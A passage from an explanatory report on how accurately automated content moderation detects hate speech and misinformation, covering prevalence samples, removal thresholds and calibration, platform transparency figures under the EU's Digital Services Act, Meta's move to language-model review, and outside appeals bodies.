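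The conclusion about resources is convincing for English and German, where the cost could be several times higher and still stay below the maximum fine. It is weaker for Arabic and Turkish. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German to prevent a similar share of exposure, partly because of the number of tweets and partly because the classifiers rank Arabic hate speech poorly. A better classifier would directly lower the cost, so classifier quality is a large part of the problem for these languages. Perspective, the best public ranker in eleven of the twelve samples, will also shut down at the end of 2026.

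### What a single day leaves out

All the HateDay and enforcement results come from Twitter on one day, 21 September 2022. One news event can change whom people attack and how much, and Twitter's owner, rules and staff have since changed. The researchers expect triage to be feasible on Facebook and YouTube too, because text-based hate is similarly rare there, but they didn't test this. They labelled only text, so the figures exclude hate in images, video and sound.

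Even HateDay, the largest labelling effort in the field, contains few hateful tweets, with 58 in its English sample of 30,000 and 52 in its American sample. Perspective's score of 10.1% on the English tweets has a margin of error of 3.5 points either way, so rankings of two classifiers in one language are often unreliable. The country samples are less representative than the language samples, because only about a quarter of users give a location that software can identify.

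The largest gap in the evidence concerns the classifiers that platforms run, which they keep private. These classifiers may well outperform Perspective, since they can use more than a post's text, but outsiders can't tell by how much without a test on a random sample of posts.

### No comparable sample for false claims

For misinformation, the closest counterpart to HateDay is a pair of surveys of six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback published them as *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) and *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). It asked all six for random samples of 200,000 posts per language, but only LinkedIn supplied one. X rejected the request, and TikTok and YouTube gave access to search tools that can't return a random sample.

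For the second survey, the team therefore searched for about 100 keywords per language on five topics: health, climate, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics. This produced about 3.3 million posts from October 2025. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removed the irrelevant ones. The team then drew 500 posts per platform and country, giving a post with a million views 100 times the chance of one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers labelled them, and the team calculated:

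- prevalence = false or misleading / (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable)

| Platform | False or misleading | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 22.6% to 27.5% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 13.2% to 16.8% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 10.6% to 13.9% |
| X | 10.6% | 9.0% to 12.2% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 6.5% to 9.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.5% |

These shares cover only posts on the five topics. Science Feedback left out entertainment, sport and private life because expert advisers had recommended comparing false posts with others on the same topics. If posts on the five topics made up a tenth of TikTok views, the false ones would be 2.5% of all views.

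The choice of keywords also pushes the figures up or down. Half of the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were terms that often or mostly appear in misleading posts, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers dropped any of the latter that turned up no viral misinformation in the first 20 results. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) reports that keyword choice affects such estimates more than annotator reliability does. The intervals in the table account for sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers but not for keyword choice, so they are too narrow.

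The surveys did not test any classifiers, so the published scores for misinformation classifiers lack the check that HateDay provides for hate speech. That check matters because precision depends heavily on the share of posts that are false. A classifier that catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would have a precision of 84% if a quarter of the posts were false, and 14% if one in a hundred were. The higher figure might apply to a platform that runs the classifier only on popular health and politics videos, and the lower one to a platform that runs it on everything.

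LinkedIn's sample doesn't fill the gap, because fact-checkers labelled only 500 posts per country. If 1% of posts are false, the sample includes at most 20 false ones across all countries. A better starting point is the full day of tweets behind HateDay, which GESIS, a German social science institute, keeps in its archive. The obstacle is labelling them, because fact-checkers have to look things up. At ten minutes a tweet, one person would need 5,000 hours to check 30,000 tweets, many of which would make no checkable claim.

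## What platforms and regulators report about errors in use

Outsiders can't test the classifiers that platforms run, so they depend on what the companies publish. Most of the published figures describe actions, such as posts removed or decisions reversed. To interpret them, readers need to know how a platform turns a classifier's score into an action.

### From a score to an action

Suppose a classifier estimates that a post breaks the rules with probability p. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost c1. If it leaves the post up, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost c2. Removal has the lower expected cost when:

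- c1 × (1 − p) < c2 × p, which means p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

If a wrong removal is nine times as bad as a miss, a post should be removed only when the probability p that it breaks the rules is above 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. At p = 0.8, removing the post has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and leaving it up has an expected harm of 0.8. The post should stay up, even though it probably breaks the rules.

Nobody can precisely measure the harm done by wrong removals and missed violations, but every removal threshold implies a ratio between the two. A platform that removes posts at a threshold of 0.5 treats both mistakes as equally bad, and one that uses 0.99 treats a wrong removal as 99 times as bad as a missed violation. The ratio should differ between rules, because missing a credible threat does more harm than missing an insult.

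Platforms can also demote a post, which does less harm than removal if the post is harmless. For example, demotion might prevent 60% of the harm from a violating post, while wrongly demoting a harmless post might do 2 units of harm, compared with 9 for wrongly removing it.

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up | p | Below 0.77 |
| Demote | 2(1 − p) + 0.4p | 0.77 to 0.95 |
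| Remove | 9(1 − p) | Above 0.95 |

The removal threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.95 because the platform now has an option besides removing a doubtful post or doing nothing. If human review carried a loss of 0.3 and were always right, it would be the best choice for every post scored between 0.30 and 0.97. That is far more posts than moderators can read, so platforms rank the review queue.

Researchers can measure the effect of removing comments by comparing those just above a moderation threshold with those just below it, which are similar but treated differently. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) used this method to study 412 million Facebook comments. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, including by other people. Hiding a comment had only small effects, which were not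 statistically significant. Failing to delete a violation in a short thread therefore leads to more rule-breaking, which is an argument for a slightly lower deletion threshold there. The study counted comments as rule-breaking only if Facebook later hid or deleted them, so it excludes violations that Facebook missed.

### Calibration on live posts

The threshold rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 90% of the posts with a score of 0.9 really do break the rules. A classifier trained on a dataset in which half the posts are hateful may be calibrated for that mixture and badly wrong on a platform. The correction uses odds, the probability that a post is hateful divided by the probability that it isn't:

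- true odds = odds from the score × (odds of hate on the platform / odds of hate in the training set)

When a classifier is trained on a balanced dataset, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a post is hateful. On a platform where 0.5% of posts are hateful, those odds are about 200 times lower, which makes the probability about 4%. A platform that removed posts at this score would take down about 22 harmless posts for each hateful one. To be 90% sure that a post is hateful, it would need a score of 0.9994.

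This correction assumes that hateful and harmless posts look the same on the platform as in the training set, which the transfer tests show is often false. It is safer to have people label random live posts from each score band and set the threshold where the share of violations reaches the required level. Four hundred labels in a band near 0.9 give that share to within about three percentage points. Occasional labelling errors distort the estimate less here than in a random sample of all posts, because violations are common among the highest scores. The platform has to repeat this for each language and rule, and whenever the model or the topics of conversation change.

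### Proactive rate

In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the proactive rate is the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before users reported it. The calculation leaves out violations that nobody found. If a platform carries 10,000 hateful posts and removes 1,000 of them, 950 of which it found before users reported them, its proactive rate is 95% and its recall is 10%. The proactive rate would rise if users stopped reporting.

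A platform can report a high proactive rate and still miss many violations, as Meta's figures on fake accounts show. In a reply to a committee of the British parliament, Meta (2026) reported a proactive rate of 99.9% for the 1.1 billion fake accounts it acted on at Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. In its EU report on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active users in that quarter, up from 4% in the previous quarter. TikTok's proactive rate for videos was 99.1% in the same period, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

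Raw counts of removals are also a poor measure of success. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025. The figure for the second half was 112 million, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, but it included comments for the first time.

### Prevalence by views

Platforms usually measure prevalence as a share of views, as Science Feedback's surveys did, whereas HateDay measured it as a share of posts. When prevalence is measured by views, demoting a violating post lowers it, as removing the post does.

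Meta's prevalence estimates depend on people labelling a sample, so they change when reviewers label differently. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect how reviewers label the sample. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The labelling change raised Instagram's figure by about half, a larger proportional change than the reported improvement on Facebook, which was less than a third.

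Meta had also announced that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Part of the fall on Facebook could therefore come from the change in method. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used to measure prevalence, the violations they miss will stay up and also be left out of the prevalence figure. GPT-5-mini's labels may have made OpenAI's own moderation endpoint look more accurate than it is in a similar way.

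Changing the rules affects the reported figures in the same way as changing the labels. Meta rewrote its hate speech policy in 2025 to permit posts it used to ban, including some targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, and its removals for hateful content fell significantly, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Posts that no longer break a rule drop out of both the prevalence figure and the removal count, though users still see them.

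### Appeals and reversals

EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That rate covers only appealed decisions, so the error rate for all decisions could be different. If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 5% of the removals and the platform reverses 30% of those, it has reversed 15,000 removals, or 1.5% of the total. The error rate would be 30% if the platform was wrong equally often about the posts that nobody appealed.

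The true error rate is probably somewhere between the share of appealed removals that are reversed and the share of all removals that are reversed. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but many who were treated unfairly won't bother. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8%. This is not strictly a minimum error rate, because a platform may restore a post for other reasons. Meta, for example, also restores content "when circumstances change".

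### The error rates that EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break these indicators down by official EU language. Platforms took 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms and conditions, so an "error" here nearly always means a departure from company policy rather than from the law.

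The first reports on a common template were due in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the template as a way to compare moderation across platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the accuracy, precision and recall that eight platforms reported for their automated systems. These three figures can be checked against each other. If all three describe the same set of posts, they determine what share of that set broke the rules:

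- share violating = (1 − accuracy) / [recall × (1 − precision) / precision + (1 − recall)]

The term in brackets is the number of errors per violating post, counting both wrong flags and misses. The last column of the table shows the results of this formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most 1% |
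| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | At most 2% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube seem to have used something like the ordinary mix of posts, in which violations are rare. Pinterest, X and TikTok seem to have used sets made up mostly of violations, probably posts that their systems or moderators had already caught. Such sets cannot show how many violations a platform missed, so the table does not establish that X finds 99% of violations and Facebook only half. Facebook's lower figure may well be the more realistic measurement.

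TikTok's 93.8% "recall" is almost certainly not recall, because Mobile Marketing Reads gives the same figure as the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without prior human review. TikTok could have missed half of all violations and still reported that figure, and replacing moderators with software would raise it. Automation alone made 94.1% of removals in the first half of 2026, when TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

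YouTube reported that its systems found 0.15% of violating user content. Their accuracy on user content was 98.9%, which they would also have reached by flagging nothing, since about 98.9% of the items were harmless. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%. The size of the gap in recall suggests that YouTube used two different definitions, and that the systems do not differ so much in quality. It may count a decision on user content as automated only when no person was involved.

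Snapchat's reported precision of 0.94, recall of 0.95 and accuracy of 0.84 are inconsistent. That precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.90, even if the set contained no harmless posts that the system correctly left alone. The accuracy figure must describe different posts, or the figures must be averages over several systems or countries.

The breakdown by language was even worse. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the Commission's database, to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content under its terms, but the database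 contains about 170,000.

### Meta's enforcement precision

Outside its DSA reports, Meta also publishes a measure it calls enforcement precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines it as the percentage of removals that were correct, and gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram worldwide. By the end of the first half of 2026, the figures were about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, meaning that roughly one in eleven Facebook removals was a mistake.

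Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of all content, which makes them look small. It wrongly removed less than 0.1% of what people posted in the third quarter of 2025. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of every 100 billion is 100 million.

The same company's DSA report gives Facebook a precision of 96%, so the platform's error rate could be quoted as either 4% or 9%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 96% covers automated systems in the EU in late 2025 and the 91% is a worldwide average for all removals in 2026.

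If Meta removed every post that scored above a single calibrated threshold, that threshold could be at most 0.91, the average precision of the removed posts. Meta would then be treating a wrong removal as no more than about ten times worse than a miss. This is only a rough reading, because Meta uses many thresholds and human reviewers. Precision could also be much lower than this average for hateful conduct, where the rules are harder to apply than those on, say, nudity.

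A platform can easily raise its precision by removing less. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would concentrate its proactive enforcement on illegal content and the most serious violations. The company presents its higher precision since then as progress, which it is for people whose harmless posts stay up. Whether moderation improved overall also depends on how many violations now go unremoved, which precision doesn't measure. Quarterly averages also don't show short failures, such as a bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in the last quarter of 2025.

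### Language models take over the review queue

Meta said in 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas" (WBHM, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). In March 2026, it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

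According to the announcement, the systems in early tests caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. None of these examples concerns hate speech or false claims. A fake celebrity account or a scam site leaves evidence that a machine can check, such as a suspicious web address. Judging whether a joke about a religion attacks its followers is a different kind of task, so success at spotting scams is weak evidence that the systems can do it.

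In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models at Meta were already handling about half of the review requests that used to go to people. According to heise's summary of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta wants the models to handle nine out of ten review tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies the figure to staff, but it refers to review tasks. Older classifiers already removed a lot of content without human review, and the language models are replacing the people who handled the cases those classifiers passed on, which tend to be harder.

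Some Meta employees said that the company was moving too fast with AI moderation, that the models blocked or hid harmless content, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects this criticism. Sources told the *Financial Times* that the rollout is meant to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's AI investments, which Meta denies, citing quality as the reason. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* covers the same dispute.

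On 25 November 2026 the *Guardian* published an article by Aisha Down with further accounts from Meta employees. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), employees also said that the systems misjudge nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected. Meta responded that in its latest tests the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations.

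Outside counts are consistent with what the employees said but aren't conclusive. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, a monthly rate about six times as high. But more people may have known to contact the group in 2026, and the count doesn't separate wrong takedowns from correct ones.

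### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Very different systems could produce Meta's two percentages. Suppose human reviewers get 1,000 reported posts, 300 of which break the rules. They remove 240 of these and also remove 24 harmless posts, for a precision of 91%. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 264 rule-breaking posts. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, 13% fewer mistakes would leave 21, and the model is better on both counts.

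If "mistakes" means every wrong decision, including misses, the humans made 84 (60 misses and 24 wrong removals), and 13% fewer is 73. The model has only 36 misses, so it must have wrongly removed 37 harmless posts, about 50% more than the humans did. Meta's wording suggests the first meaning, but the company hasn't published a definition that rules out the second.

The source of the test posts matters even more. The table shows the results of applying the same model to a whole feed, using the favourable reading and assuming that its error rates stay the same.

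| | Humans, reported posts | Model, reported posts | Model, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violating | 300 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Violations removed | 240 | 264 | 4,400 |
| Harmless posts removed | 24 | 21 | 29,850 |
| Precision | 91% | 93% | 13% |

A model can outperform human reviewers on the posts in their review queue and still be unsuitable for moderating everything people post. Its false-positive rate would probably be lower on a feed than in the queue, since reported posts are harder to classify than small talk, but Meta would have to measure it.

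Reviewers' mistakes can be counted only against labels that someone has judged correct. According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the test labels come from the same kind of decision, the model has learned the habits of the people who label its test, much as a classifier learns the habits of its dataset's annotators. It would help to know whether the test's labelers could see the model's decision, how often they agreed with each other, and whether they were experts in the language of the post.

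An average can also hide the failures that employees describe. If the model makes 20% fewer mistakes than humans on 85% of posts, it could make 27% more on the other 15% and still average 13% fewer, assuming that humans err equally often on both. Those 15% could be all the posts in smaller languages. The language models in the earlier tests disagreed widely about the same texts, so an average for one model on one set of posts is a poor guide to other models or other posts. To back up its claim, Meta would need to publish precision and recall for each rule and language, measured on a random sample of reviewed posts and another of all posts. The people labeling those posts should not have seen the model's answers.

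### False claims: matching, fact-checks and notes

Platforms mostly don't ask a classifier whether a post is true. They ask whether it repeats a claim that a person has already checked. The usual method has four steps:

1. Software converts each checked claim and each new post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It retrieves the checked claims closest to the new post.
3. A slower model compares the post with each of them and decides whether it makes the same claim.
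4. The platform labels or demotes the post, or sends it to a person.

Copies and light edits of a false claim are easy to match. Posts that repeat the claim to refute it, or that make it true by changing one detail, such as a year, are harder. They resemble HateCheck's examples of negated and quoted hate, on which classifiers did very badly.

A wrong fact-check verdict can mislabel far more posts than errors in matching posts to it. If a correct verdict is matched to 10,000 posts and 98% of the matches are right, 200 posts get a wrong label. If the verdict is wrong, the 9,800 posts that do make the claim are all mislabeled. Matching also misses false claims that nobody has checked. If 30% of false posts repeat a checked claim and the software finds 90% of those, the system's overall recall is 27%.

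Matching depends on fact-checkers' verdicts, and on 7 January 2025 Meta announced the end of the programme that supplied them in the United States. Under that programme, independent organisations rated posts, and Facebook reduced the reach of those rated false. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, which X also uses. Unlike a "false" rating, a note on Meta's platforms doesn't reduce a post's reach. In the EU, Meta's advertising rules still refer to third-party fact-checkers' ratings, such as "False", "Altered", "Partly false" and "Missing context". Meta said in its EU disinformation report that it is still evaluating whether such practices should apply.

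Community Notes provides little data for training or testing classifiers, because a post without a note isn't necessarily true. In the second half of 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes to other countries. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes the Board's task as identifying which factors to consider in each country.

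Meta told the British committee that it can't give prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for bullying and other violations of its rules. Instead, it gave figures on fake accounts and covert influence networks. These may be related to false claims, but Meta says it investigates such networks for their behaviour, not their content, so the figures don't measure how much of what users see is false.

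### Appeals outside the company

The DSA also lets EU users take a moderation decision to an independent dispute body. The largest set of published evidence comes from one of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) summarises the centre's second transparency report, which covers April 2025 to March 2026.

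| Cases in which the Centre saw the content | Platform's decision judged wrong |
|---|---|
| All reviewed cases (nearly 3,000) | 59% |
| Content left up, all rules | 63% |
| Content removed, all rules | 52% |
| Reported hate speech left up | 70% |
| – on TikTok | 83% |
| – on Instagram | 74% |
| – on Facebook | 61% |
| – on YouTube | 58% |

These shares are much higher than the error rate for all decisions, because people bring a case only if they think the platform got it wrong and it is worth the trouble. Civil-society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the hate speech cases, and they presumably chose clear ones. The ranking of platforms may therefore reflect which posts the organisations reported on each. The figures do show that platforms wrongly remove some posts and wrongly leave others up, and that outsiders applying the platforms' own rules consider many of these mistakes plain.

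In over 7,000 of the Centre's more than 10,000 decisions, the platform didn't give it the post or account to review, so the user won by default. Counting those defaults as errors would raise the reversal rate from 59% to about 88%, but they provide no evidence of whether the moderation was correct. The European Commission reported that bodies like the Centre overturned 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025, though that figure may include defaults as well as reviewed cases.

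Account bans are the largest category of complaint and the least examined. Meta supplied the necessary content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 admissible complaints about banned Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre sided with the user in about a third of the cases it could review. So a fair number of the bans were justified, but the sample is tiny and Meta determined which cases were in it.

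Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that users whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. That conflicts with Meta's March announcement, which gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example of decisions where people would keep a key role. If similar models decide both the ban and the appeal, they are likely to share errors, and a low reversal rate would be weak evidence that the bans were right.

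Platforms have to consider the Centre's decisions but don't have to follow them. Of the more than 1,000 hate speech decisions that organisations had sought, the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

### Pressure for better measurement

In 2026 the Oversight Board invited public comments on the use of language models in moderation. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a submission from a non-profit that monitors antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video that such models would have to catch. It shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz over the text "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which refers to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". No word in the caption is hateful, so a classifier that read only the text would probably pass the video. The Board has also taken up its first case on how Meta disables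 accounts.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the regulator Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias a technology is before recommending in its codes that platforms use it to look for content. Ofcom can also order a platform to use particular software, but only if the software has met minimum standards of accuracy that a government minister has approved. That power covers terrorism and child sexual abuse material but not hate speech or misinformation, so it sets no minimum precision for the classifiers discussed here.

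The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in April 2020 that the automated moderation that platforms adopted during the pandemic should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. It has since dropped the demand that the automation be temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), York and McSherry accept that the technology will remain. Their sequel, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (2026), covers what companies and policymakers should do about it.

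According to 2021 press reports on internal Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This more plausibly means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, than that Facebook deleted three quarters of all peaceful posts in Arabic. The DSA's breakdown by language should bring such failures to light, but it covers only the official languages of the EU, which don't include Arabic.
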